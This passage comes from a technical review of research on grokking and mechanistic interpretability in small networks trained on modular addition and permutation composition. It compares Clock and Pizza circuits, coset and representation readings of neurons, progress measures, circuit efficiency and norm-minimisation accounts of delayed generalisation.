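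The exception is the architecture in the margin theorem, which has one-hot inputs and one hidden layer. These networks learned about n/2 frequencies. Adding either a trainable input representation or another hidden layer reduced this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, but weight decay might explain it. An extra layer makes the output a product of more weights, and with more factors, weight decay favours a few large contributions over many small ones. This would be another reason why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used so few frequencies.

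Some of the claimed universality follows from the definition. According to the proof, any sinusoidal neuron responds to approximate cosets, so finding them adds little once the neurons are known to be sinusoidal. The main evidence is the fitted waves, the frequency counts, and the preference, in networks trained modulo 66, for frequencies that produce exact cosets. That preference doesn't follow from the neurons being sinusoidal.

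Zhong and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean how the network combines two inputs on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it to mean how the whole network combines its frequencies. A Clock and a Pizza can therefore be different algorithms in the first sense and the same algorithm in the second.

### Clock and Pizza networks compared neuron group by neuron group

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* that the two transformers are alike even in how they handle a single frequency. They take all the first-layer neurons at one frequency and record each one's total before activation for every pair (a, b). Each pair becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

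The shape of this cloud depends on the phases. Write x and y for the angles of the two inputs. If a neuron uses the same phase φ for both, its total is

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = (cos x + cos y) cos φ − (sin x + sin y) sin φ

All such neurons depend on the inputs only through the two sums in brackets, so the cloud is a flat disc. If the two phases vary independently, the neurons depend on cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y separately, and the cloud is a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. A layer made only of simple neurons cannot produce the Clock's circle, where all pairs with the same sum land on the same point.

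The researchers applied this to the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, so both had discs. They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures, which they compare as follows:

| Architecture | Usual first-layer shape | Dependence of the right answer's score on a − b |
|---|---|---|
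| No attention, input representations added | Disc | Strong |
| Constant attention | Disc | Usually strong |
| Learned attention | Disc | Varies widely between runs |
| No attention, input representations kept separate | Torus | Weak |

For each architecture, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues plotted where in the addition table each neuron responded most strongly, which indicates its phases. They measured the distance between these distributions with a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two kinds of transformer were 0.03 apart, while networks with separate inputs were between 0.17 and 0.29 from all the others. The disc is also a flattened projection of the torus, so they treat all four architectures as variants of one solution.

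Their appendix weakens this conclusion. When they recalculated gradient symmetricity for all possible inputs and answers, the distance between the two kinds of transformer was 0.78, which their table labels a very strong difference, compared with 0.21 for distance irrelevance. Neither measure classified every network correctly, but the scores clearly respond to the inputs differently. The two kinds of transformer also had different step sizes and weight decay, so attention may not be the only cause.

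The networks with separate inputs have low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, although they have no attention. This supports the view of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues that the two measures detect whether neurons use different phases for the two inputs, not whether a network multiplies its inputs through attention.

The first-layer features of Clock and Pizza networks are thus much more alike than the original account suggested. The networks still compute different functions, because their scores depend on a − b to different degrees even when both get every sum right. A shorter paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, places Pizza-like neurons in the first layer of both architectures and Clock-like terms in later layers and the scores, which would mean that part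 of the dispute was about which part of the network to examine.

Other researchers have not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites the two separate algorithms and also the proposal that unifies them, while *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still calls the standard transformer a Clock.

### Two readings of permutation networks

Researchers have also disagreed about networks of the same architecture trained on the same task. Each network learned to combine two permutations, a and b, from the 120 permutations of five objects. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, propose that such a network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the product with the matrix for each candidate answer c. The comparison uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which is largest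 when c is right. The matrices come from irreducible representations, which also determine the neurons in the maximum-margin theorem for groups.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple case that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. They found neurons that respond to cosets, which here are sets of permutations such as all those that send object 1 to position 5.

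One neuron can test whether two permutations, applied in sequence, send object 1 to position 5. This happens only when the first permutation sends object 1 to the position that the second sends to position 5. The neuron gives the five possible intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first permutation and the opposite values for the second, so the two values cancel only when the positions match. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of object and final position, and together they identify the combined permutation.

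Both readings can describe the same scores. Suppose a network scores each candidate answer c by counting how many of the five objects c sends to the same position as the correct combination does. The count is 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for any other, because two different permutations can't agree on exactly four objects. This count is also the trace of the 5 × 5 matrix that applies the correct combination and then undoes c. Subtracting 1 gives the trace in a four-dimensional irreducible representation. We therefore couldn't tell from the scores alone whether the network had counted matches or multiplied matrices.

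Stander and colleagues therefore examined the neurons of 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six. More than 99 per cent of the neurons had activations that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant within those cosets. The output weights of neurons that responded to the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was close to zero for neurons whose subgroups differed only by a relabelling of the objects, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation.

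Stander and colleagues also replaced ReLU with the absolute value after training. If neurons signal a match by cancelling to zero, this should lower the loss, because ReLU also outputs zero for negative totals, while the absolute value is zero only when the total is zero. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argue that the matrix reading doesn't predict this improvement.

### Combining the two readings

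In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons. In their account, each neuron uses a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices only rearrange. For the four-dimensional representation above, five evenly spaced vectors form such a set, and each permutation of the objects permutes the vectors in the same way.

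They prove that a neuron's input weights have this form exactly when they use a single representation and are constant on cosets. Neither property implies the other. The trace of a representation's matrix uses one representation but usually isn't constant on cosets, while many functions that are constant on cosets mix several representations.

The combined account also explains the earlier puzzle of why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of these permutations much more often than another of the same size. Ranking representations only by size can't explain the difference. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the more common representation and ten for the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so the more common one takes 25 neurons and the other takes 100.

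Representations are also useful for describing training. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses them to analyse what networks learn on finite groups in general, just as theorists use frequencies to analyse addition.

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof of accuracy. For each trained network, a program builds an idealised version that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the two networks' scores could differ. If the idealised network scores the correct answer above every other answer by more than this difference, the trained network must also get that problem right. Because the idealised network is symmetric, the program has to run it only once, which makes the whole procedure about three times as fast as checking every pair of permutations.

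This program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks, while a similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. Wu and colleagues note that this isn't strong evidence against the coset explanation, since they may have translated it into a program too pessimistically. They are also cautious about the earlier interventions, because repeating them on a network that couldn't fit the coset explanation gave results that pointed in the same direction.

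Their own program also failed to guarantee anything for about half of the networks. Many of these lacked some of the pairs of vectors that the explanation requires, or their neurons didn't share a common direction, which it also requires. Networks without the common direction had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests training had stopped at a worse solution. Yet the neurons in all 100 networks used single representations and were concentrated on cosets, so describing individual neurons would not have revealed the difference.

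## What changes inside a network before it generalises late

To learn when a network's algorithm appeared, researchers save copies of the weights during training and look for parts of the finished algorithm in the early copies, because comparing finished networks cannot show the timing. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a network that grokked in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, and found that the algorithm developed well before held-out accuracy rose.

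Their main network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Its input was the symbols a, b and =, and they trained it to predict a + b modulo 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and they used all of it at every step. They used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 per cent, while held-out accuracy took around 10,000 steps to come close.

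### Reading the algorithm from the final weights

Nanda and colleagues started by analysing the transformer at the end of training. Its first weight matrix stores 128 numbers for each input. When they decomposed this matrix into waves over the inputs, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength. The later layers used five of these (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call the key frequencies.

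The weights that turn the neurons' outputs into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine at each key frequency. What remained had less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. This made it possible to work out what the neurons supply to each pattern. For the cosine at frequency 14 it was mainly

44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y

where x and y are the angles of a and b at that frequency. If the two coefficients were equal, this would be a multiple of cos(x + y). Across the ten patterns, a single wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variation. Combining these waves with the output patterns gives the scores of the Clock algorithm.

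As in the p = 7 example, one frequency alone would give the right answer only a small lead. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990.

Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation to test whether the network relies on the patterns in its weights. When they kept only the key frequencies in the scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. When they removed the ten patterns, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Four more runs from other random starts produced the same algorithm but used different sets of three or four key frequencies.

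Other grokked networks have a less clean frequency structure. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5 per cent of the energy in a transformer's input weights, but only about 75 per cent in networks without attention. One of the transformer's five was frequency 0, which is just a constant.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned these removal tests into two progress measures, which they could compute for any saved copy of the network. One is the restricted loss, which is the loss after removing everything from the network's scores except the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. A low restricted loss means these waves are enough to produce the right answers.

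To calculate the excluded loss, the researchers removed the key waves, kept everything else and measured the loss on the training data. They expected memorised answers to be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few would raise the loss only slightly. But a network that uses the key waves to fit its training data should lose that fit.

The two measures divided the main run into three phases:

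| Phase | Steps | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle phase, the training loss hardly changes for 8,000 steps, but the rising excluded loss shows that the network increasingly uses a different method to fit the same sums. Its sum of squared weights falls at the same time. Held-out accuracy jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorised answers, which until then interfere with the new algorithm on held-out sums.

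In all five runs, the network had memorised the training data after about 1,400 steps, but the timing of the later phases varied between runs. The network generalised without a delay when trained on at least 60 per cent of the table, and had not generalised after 40,000 steps when trained on 20 per cent or less.

Without weight decay, the network never generalised and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Nanda and colleagues also conclude that weaker decay lengthens the delay, and their plots show this, although they seem to have swapped the step counts they quote for decays of 0.3 and 3. Late generalisation does not always require weight decay, since Power and colleagues and Gromov saw it without any.

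### Structure that leaves no trace in the final weights

Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which nobody knows until training has finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes how researchers typically derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to copies of the network saved earlier in training. This measures how much of the eventual solution exists at each step. If some other partial solution forms and then disappears, the restricted loss omits its waves, and in the excluded loss they look like memorisation.

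In a footnote, Nanda and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to calculate the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. This does not require knowing which frequencies the network ends up using, and they report that the curves look broadly similar. The method still assumes that the relevant structure consists of waves, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects to this assumption.

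*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked every frequency in the input weights of small networks without attention. All the frequencies were present at similar strength at the start, but only three to five survived. When training was repeated from the same input weights, a frequency's chance of survival had a correlation of 0.85 with its starting strength. Strength and growth after only four steps predicted the outcome in 84 per cent of cases. The measurements do not settle whether the losing frequencies were useful before they disappeared.

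He and colleagues found a clearer example of temporary structure when they trained their network on three quarters of the table for p = 23, with a weight decay of 2. The network first memorised the sums whose mirror image, with a and b exchanged, was also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training sums fell to zero. It memorised these other sums only later, and the final weights contain no record of this order.

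Mirror-image sums, such as (a, b) and (b, a), can also make memorisation look like generalisation. This network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so it has to give both sums the same answer. Once it has memorised its training set, it therefore also gets a held-out sum right if the training set contains its mirror image. With three quarters of the table in the training set, this alone produces roughly 70 per cent held-out accuracy.

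He and colleagues tracked phase alignment, the purity of each neuron's frequency and the weight norm, and also divided training into three stages. But in their network the norm kept growing during the first stage of generalisation, while weight decay pruned the losing frequencies within each neuron. Weight decay became the stronger force only after about 10,000 steps. A falling norm, as in the transformer, is therefore not a reliable sign that a generalising circuit is forming.

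### Two circuits and their cost

The three phases describe what grows and shrinks, but they don't explain why generalisation replaces memorisation. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose that the network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, two internal mechanisms that both fit the training data. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm.

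Increasing the scores for correct answers keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss, but weight decay penalises the larger weight norm this requires. If the generalising circuit can produce the same scores with a smaller norm, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one. Generalisation comes late because the generalising circuit also grows more slowly.

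Varma and colleagues used a simulation to check that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. It had two fixed tables of answers, one right everywhere and the other right only on the training set, and training adjusted only how strongly each table contributed. Grokking occurred when the memorising table needed twice the norm of the general one and the general one grew more slowly. When both grew at the same speed, generalisation was not delayed. When the general table needed the larger norm, the held-out loss never fell.

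They also solved for the minimum. Suppose circuit i contributes with strength wᵢ and needs a norm of Pᵢ at strength 1, and the output scales as the power κ of the weights. The total penalty is then proportional to

sum over circuits of wᵢ^(2/κ) Pᵢ²

If the circuits give identical scores on the training data, the training loss depends only on their total strength, so the minimum divides that total in the way that gives the smallest weight-decay penalty. When κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit has all the strength. When κ is below 2, the circuits share the total in proportion to Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ)). The simulation used κ = 1.2 and norms of 1 and 2, so the exponent is −3 and the generalising circuit has eight times the strength of the other.

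### The critical dataset size

A rule that correctly answers every sum is equally efficient however many examples the training set contains, but a memorised table becomes less efficient with each added example. There should therefore be a critical dataset size below which memorising is more efficient.

To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They measured the weight norm that memorising and generalising networks needed to produce scores of a given size. The memorising networks were trained on random labels, and the generalising networks were those where more than 95 per cent of the scores' norm lay in waves in a + b − c. The memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew and the generalising networks did not, although runs varied a good deal.

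The researchers used the critical size to predict a previously unreported effect, that a network that has already grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size. Their experiments confirmed this, and they named the effect ungrokking. Held-out accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, even though they had only removed examples and the network already got the remaining ones right. The threshold was almost the same at every strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because changing the decay changes the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

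Near the critical training-set size, the memorising and generalising circuits are about equally efficient, and the network might settle on a mixture of the two. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls this outcome semi-grokking, which its theory permits but doesn't require. The paper reports training ten networks at each of 20 training-set sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. At least six of the 200 runs clearly ended with middling held-out accuracy, and the paper's example reached 83 per cent.

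In many other runs, accuracy plateaued at an intermediate level and then changed again. One run, with 1,532 examples, stayed at about 55 per cent for ten million steps, then rose to 100 per cent as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Anyone who stopped that run during the plateau would have mistaken the mixture for the end state.

Such mixtures don't quite fit the formula above. A transformer multiplies more than two layers of weights, so κ is probably above 2, and only one circuit should remain. Perhaps the formula fails because it gives each circuit its own weights, while circuits in a real network share the same matrices.

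### Which circuit wins, and from where

Circuit efficiency is an endpoint argument because it compares circuits at the minimum of the penalised loss, where their learning speeds make no difference. It resembles Wei and colleagues' theorem about small penalties, because if one measures a circuit by the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers, its efficiency is its margin at a given norm. The learning speeds determine only how long memorisation lasts. Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit is learned more slowly, partly because of Nanda and colleagues' measurements, and leave open why.

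Ungrokking is good evidence for the endpoint account, because networks that start with the generalising solution still lose it when the data favour the other one. But the starting point also affects the result. One run that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent held-out accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that started from the generalising solution ended at the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the final state depended on the data alone, the two numbers of examples should be much closer. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept".

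They also compared networks trained on small datasets from generalising weights with networks trained on the same datasets from random weights. The networks that started from generalising weights ended with lower training loss in every run, so training from random weights had not reached the global minimum.

Varma and colleagues regard their reliance on weight decay as the biggest limitation, since grokking also happens without it. They suspect that an implicit bias of gradient descent has the same effect in those cases, and cite Lyu and Li's margin theorem as one possibility. They are also cautious about their method of separating the circuits during training. It classes every wave in a + b − c as generalising and the rest of the scores as memorising. Both circuits raise the right answer's score on training sums, so it tends to overestimate the generalising circuit.

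### Features that change at a nearly flat loss

The transformer's training loss looked flat while its circuit formed, but cross-entropy can look flat on a plot and still fall by a large factor. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) therefore measured the variation in loss at every step in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on 80 per cent of the addition table for p = 31. After a search over settings, they fixed a window from update 4,500 to 12,000, and only then drew the random starts and data splits for 20 new runs.

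In all 20 runs, the network got every training sum right throughout the window, and the training loss varied by 6.3 to 7.8 per cent. Over the same period, held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 92 and 98 per cent. The training loss stayed high, at about 1.5, compared with 3.4 for a uniform guess. At a loss of 1.5, the network typically gives the right answer a probability of about 0.22, which is enough to rank it first among 31 answers. The loss measures this probability, which can stay the same while the features change.

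To test whether the features were already useful, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan regularly refitted the output weights by penalised linear regression on the training sums. They used the refitted weights only for measurement. The refit first reached 90 per cent held-out accuracy at update 6,500 in every run, and the network itself reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The features could therefore support the right answers more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights produced them. In a transformer, however, the same refit lagged behind the network unless they restricted it to the eight strongest frequencies.

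### The Fourier fraction

Their other measure, the Fourier fraction, can be calculated without key frequencies. They record each neuron's output for all p² sums, subtract its average, and calculate what share of the remaining energy (the sum of the squared values) comes from functions of a + b alone. During the window, the fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12.

That looks far from complete, but a perfect network doesn't score 1. Even the maximum-margin network of Morwani and colleagues scores only 2/5. Up to a constant factor, each of its neurons outputs the square of cos x + cos y, where x and y are the two input angles, including their phases. As in the expansion of Gromov's neuron, the result is a constant plus waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b, with heights of 1, 1, ½ and ½. Subtracting the average removes the constant. The four remaining waves are independent of one another, and the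 energy of each is proportional to its squared height. The waves in a + b and a − b therefore have energies of 1 each, and the waves in 2a and 2b have ¼ each. The fraction is

1 / (1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/5

The phases don't affect it, and the result is the same for every neuron, so it holds for the whole network.

The trained networks used ReLU, for which the corresponding value is much lower. If one averages the ReLU of cos x + cos y over all pairs with the same sum, (2/π)|cos((x + y)/2)| remains. For large p, the fraction is then

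(4/π²)(½ − 4/π²) / (½ − 16/π⁴) ≈ 0.11

By this calculation, the networks reach the level of pure cosine neurons when the fraction rises to 0.12. Their weights may not be cosines, though, because other patterns can give the same fraction.

The useful waves' share of the total energy rose sixfold mostly because everything else lost energy, which resembles cleanup more than circuit formation. The energy of the useful waves increased by only 22 to 31 per cent during the window, while the total energy fell to about a fifth of its earlier value.

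### The optimiser and the constructed starts

The flat loss depends on an unusual way of training. Ordinary gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, but Kumar and Sankaranarayanan give every update a fixed length, apart from weight decay. In the first layer they also move the weights equally far along each independent direction of the gradient, as the optimiser Muon does, but without momentum. Deeper networks trained with a plain normalised gradient still generalised late, but their training loss kept falling as they generalised.

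Even with the special updates, the loss fell by 1.5 to 3.4 per cent while held-out accuracy rose from 10 to 90 per cent. The researchers then registered a stricter test for p = 23, which allowed the loss almost no fall before accuracy reached 90 per cent. Only 10 of 20 runs passed, and the test required 18. All 20 new runs passed a second test, which followed them only until accuracy reached 50 per cent.

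They also prove two theorems about networks of this kind, but only for starting weights they construct by hand. The first requires a prime of at least 101 and more than half a million neurons. At the start, one group of neurons adds correctly, while another, active only on held-out sums, pushes the network towards wrong answers. Held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100 per cent as the second group decays, so the theorem describes how interference is removed from an algorithm that is present from the beginning. The second theorem covers random training sets and arbitrarily low loss, but needs p²(p − 1)² neurons and starting weights built from the training data. Neither theorem shows that training from random weights reaches such a state.

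## Whether late generalisation is a slow approach to the end state

Endpoint and trajectory accounts would be compatible if training first fitted the examples in whatever way was quickest, then moved slowly to the solution given by the endpoint formula. Grokking would be this slow second stage. The two-weight model with weight decay behaves this way. To tell whether a neural network does too, one has to work out where the quick fit leaves the weights, what moves them afterwards, and whether they reach the formula's solution.

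### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits its training examples quickly through lazy training, using its initial random features as a kernel method would, and adapts those features only later. The delay before generalisation should then depend on how slowly the features change and how poorly the initial features suit the task.

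Multiplying a network's output by a constant changes how fast it learns features. A large constant makes training lazy, as large starting weights do. Dividing the learning rate by the square of the constant keeps the early fit equally fast. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, lowering the constant almost removed the delay before generalisation, and raising it made the delay longer. The starting weights were the same size throughout, so large starting weights probably promote grokking because they make training lazy.

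Kumar and colleagues varied the fit between features and task by using random inputs and taking the labels from the eigenvectors of the network's starting kernel. A lazy network learns the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues most easily. The network generalised immediately when the target was the first eigenvector, late when it was the 70th, and never when it was the 100th.

The main example is a regression task with D random inputs, where the target is half the square of one weighted sum of them. The number of examples needed grows as D² for a lazy network, but only as D for a network that learns features. Between these sizes, the network can generalise only after its features change. The held-out loss first gets worse because the starting features favour linear functions, so the network initially fits a linear function to the quadratic target.

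In this example, the output scale changed both the delay and the final held-out loss. In the limit of a very large scale, the network stays lazy and ends at the poor kernel solution. These runs had no weight decay to pull them all towards a common end state, and the lazy-to-rich account doesn't predict one.

### A theorem with a sharp switch

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove that adding weight decay ends the lazy phase at a predictable time. They start the weights at a large factor α times a fixed direction, and choose the direction so that the network initially outputs 0. They assume the output is a smooth function of the weights and scales as a fixed power of them.

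Weight decay of strength λ shrinks all the weights together. At time t they are still close to the starting direction, multiplied by

α exp(−λt)

While this factor is large, a very small turn away from the starting direction changes the output enough to fit the data. The network therefore remains lazy even though its norm is falling. Laziness ends when the factor is about 1, at time

t = (ln α)/λ

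For α = 1,000 and λ = 0.001, the switching time is about 6,900 units. The factor is still 4 when training is 20 per cent short of that time, and it has fallen to 0.25 by 20 per cent after it. The theorem describes the limit in which α grows and λ shrinks as a power of α. In this limit, the network computes the kernel solution at any fixed percentage before the switching time, and within any fixed percentage after it there is a moment when the weights are close to a KKT point. The corresponding optimisation problem is to find the smallest weights that fit the data for squared error, or the maximum-margin problem for two-class classification with an exponential loss.

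This theorem comes closer than any other result to joining the two kinds of account, and it can cover modular addition. Gromov's network is smooth, its output scales as the cube of its weights, and with squared error one can treat each of its p scores as a separate regression example. The network must also start with zero output and be wide enough for its starting features to be linearly independent. But the theorem doesn't establish that the KKT point has Fourier features or the smallest possible norm. As Boursier and colleagues point out, it also doesn't guarantee anything about what happens after that moment.

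Lyu and colleagues illustrate the switch with a diagonal linear network that classifies inputs with d entries, only k of which matter. The kernel solution has the largest margin for its ℓ2 norm and needs on the order of kd examples. The best solution after the switch has the largest margin for its ℓ1 norm and needs only about k² log d. With d = 100,000, k = 3 and 256 examples, held-out accuracy stayed poor for a long time and then jumped to 100 per cent.

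They then chose data that suited the kernel solution better. With 32 examples, the network's held-out accuracy reached 100 per cent early in training and later fell to nearly 50 per cent, which is chance level. They call this "misgrokking". The network had again moved slowly to its predicted end state, but this time the end state generalised worse than the early solution. An endpoint account of late training therefore explains late generalisation only if one can also show that the endpoint generalises.

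### How much data each phase needs

*Why Do You Grok?* explains why the lazy solution fails on modular addition in so many architectures. With one-hot inputs and random starting weights, training treats all the numbers alike, so a lazy network would learn the addition table equally well if the numbers' names were shuffled. To do well on addition, it would therefore have to do well on every shuffled table too. A kernel method trained on n examples can only combine n fixed functions, which is too few to approximate so many tables.

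The paper proves that lazy networks with this symmetry need at least a constant fraction of the whole table to generalise, however large p is. Such a network can still fit its training examples perfectly, so the theory predicts both the early fit and the failure on held-out sums.

Networks that learn features can generalise from a fraction of the table that shrinks as p grows. If no weight is too large and the margin is large enough, about p^(5/3) of the p² sums are enough, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, this is 22 per cent of the table for p = 97 and 10 per cent for p = 997. If the task also gives a candidate answer as a third input, the required fraction falls roughly as 1/p.

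The experiments are consistent with this explanation. The network's kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training sums, then changed a great deal. Smaller starting weights removed the gap between training and held-out accuracy.

The bounds for the late phase limit the size of the largest weight, while Lyu and colleagues' theorem concerns the sum of squared weights. The two papers agree on how the early phase ends but describe different end states. This is reasonable if different optimisers favour different norms, but it means that leaving the lazy regime does not by itself determine the final network.

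### Norm minimisation after the fit

Boursier and colleagues don't require a lazy phase. Their theorem applies wherever the first fit happens to end, and one can derive the slow motion from the flow equation. On the set of perfect fits, the gradient of the loss is zero, so only the pull of weight decay, −λw, remains. Part of this pull points along the set and part of it points away. When the second part moves the weights slightly off the set, the loss pushes them back. The first part meets no resistance, which leaves

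dw/dt = −λ P(w) w

where P(w) keeps only the component along the set. This is gradient flow on the squared norm, confined to perfect fits. Changing λ changes the speed but not the path, which accounts for the 1/λ timescale in their theorem.

As λ goes to zero, the final weights provably approach KKT points of the problem of finding the perfect fit with the smallest norm. If the confined flow ends at a strict local minimum of the norm, training ends there too.

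A local minimum can be far from the best one. Take a network with two weights whose output for the input (x₁, x₂) is w₁³x₁ + w₂³x₂, and train it on the input (1, 2) with target 5. It has two strict local minima of the norm among its perfect fits:

| Final weights | Squared norm | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1.71, 0) | 2.92 | 10 |
| (0, 1.36) | 1.84 | −2.5 |

If the first fit leaves w₁ more than twice as large as w₂, the weights move towards the first row as their norm falls. If it leaves w₁ less than twice as large, they move towards the second. The starting weights therefore still determine which function the network ends up computing, even with infinite training time, whereas weight decay erased their influence in the linear two-weight model.

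For modular addition, the stronger guarantee probably doesn't apply, which would leave only the weaker statement about KKT points. If a network's phases exactly cancel the unwanted terms, rotating the phases together changes neither its function nor its norm, so the network cannot be a strict minimum. The theorem also excludes classification with separable data, because the weights never converge without weight decay.

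Boursier and colleagues tested matrix completion on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with half its entries hidden. Gradient descent fitted the known entries by about time 1, but the fitted matrix had many large singular values. With λ = 0.001, all but three of these started to shrink at around time 100, and by about time 10,000 the network had recovered the true matrix.

### Simulating the slow phase alone

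Musat proves a similar result and then tests whether norm minimisation alone is enough to produce Fourier features. The proof assumes that the set of perfect fits has no singular points, such as places where it crosses itself. This holds for almost all target values, but modular addition could be an exception because its targets are all exactly 0 or 1. For example, a model with output w₁w₂ and target 0 has two lines of perfect fits, and weight decay moves the weights to the point where they cross.

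In small ReLU networks trained on addition with squared error, Musat compared each update with the direction that reduces the norm fastest while keeping a perfect fit. The two matched most closely during late generalisation.

For the simulation, Musat assumes that the output weights adjust instantly, so that they are always the smallest ones that fit the training sums given the current first layer. Up to a factor of λ, the first layer then reduces

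‖W‖² + trace(Yᵀ (HHᵀ)⁻¹ Y)

Here W contains the first-layer weights, H the neurons' outputs on the training sums, and Y the targets. The second term is the squared norm of those smallest output weights. The output weights can be smaller when the first layer has more useful features.

The simulation used p = 37, 512 ReLU neurons and 70 per cent of the 703 unordered pairs. Training error was zero from the first step because the output weights always fitted exactly, but held-out accuracy stayed at chance for 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000. In the first layer, the cosine and sine parts of each frequency grew to equal lengths and became perpendicular, which arranged the numbers on circles.

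This is good evidence that a slow reduction of the norm can produce both the delay and the features. However, the test examines features and does not compare the simulated weights with those of a normally trained network. The theory also covers only squared error, so it does not apply to the cross-entropy networks in the margin theorem.

### What drives feature learning after the fit

Norm minimisation determines the direction of the slow movement but doesn't explain how a pull towards zero makes individual features grow. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) explains this for two-layer networks with squared error by dividing training into three stages.

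In the first stage, the output layer fits the training data using random hidden features. Weight decay prevents the fit from being quite exact, and the small remaining error sends a gradient back to the hidden layer. For a wide network and small decay, this gradient is proportional to the strength of the decay. In the second stage, it makes each neuron climb an energy function on its own:

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

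Here X contains the training inputs, w contains the neuron's input weights, σ is the activation and Y is the table of labels with the average subtracted. The energy is high when the neuron's outputs differ strongly between sums with different answers. In the third stage, the neurons interact. Similar ones push each other apart, and the gradient starts to favour features the network still lacks.

For squared activation and the full addition table with an odd modulus, Tian proves that the local maxima of E are exactly the single-frequency neurons and that E is equally high at the maxima for every frequency, so the starting weights again determine which frequency a neuron learns. If a neuron has the best possible output weights of a given length, its utility in the theory of dormant neurons is proportional to √E. Feature learning after the fit therefore leads to the same neurons as both feature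 learning from very small weights and the margin theorem.

With fewer examples, the maxima that generalise can disappear and give way to others that don't. Tian derives how many examples are needed to keep the generalising ones, and the experiments fit the predicted boundary well.

Tian also tested the role of weight decay by training a network with 2,048 neurons on 40 per cent of the table for modulus 71, averaging over 15 random starts. The network generalised late with a decay of 0.0002 and did not generalise without decay. With decay, the output weights changed a great deal first, and then the hidden weights changed.

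He and colleagues note that their three stages resemble Tian's, but in their account memorisation already involves a distorted version of the race between frequencies, so the hidden features are not simply random when the network first fits its data. They predict clean single-frequency neurons once weight decay has pruned the losing frequencies, but give no formula for the delay. Their theorems about the race assume the full table, so their account of the later stages rests on experiments.

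### A formula for the delay

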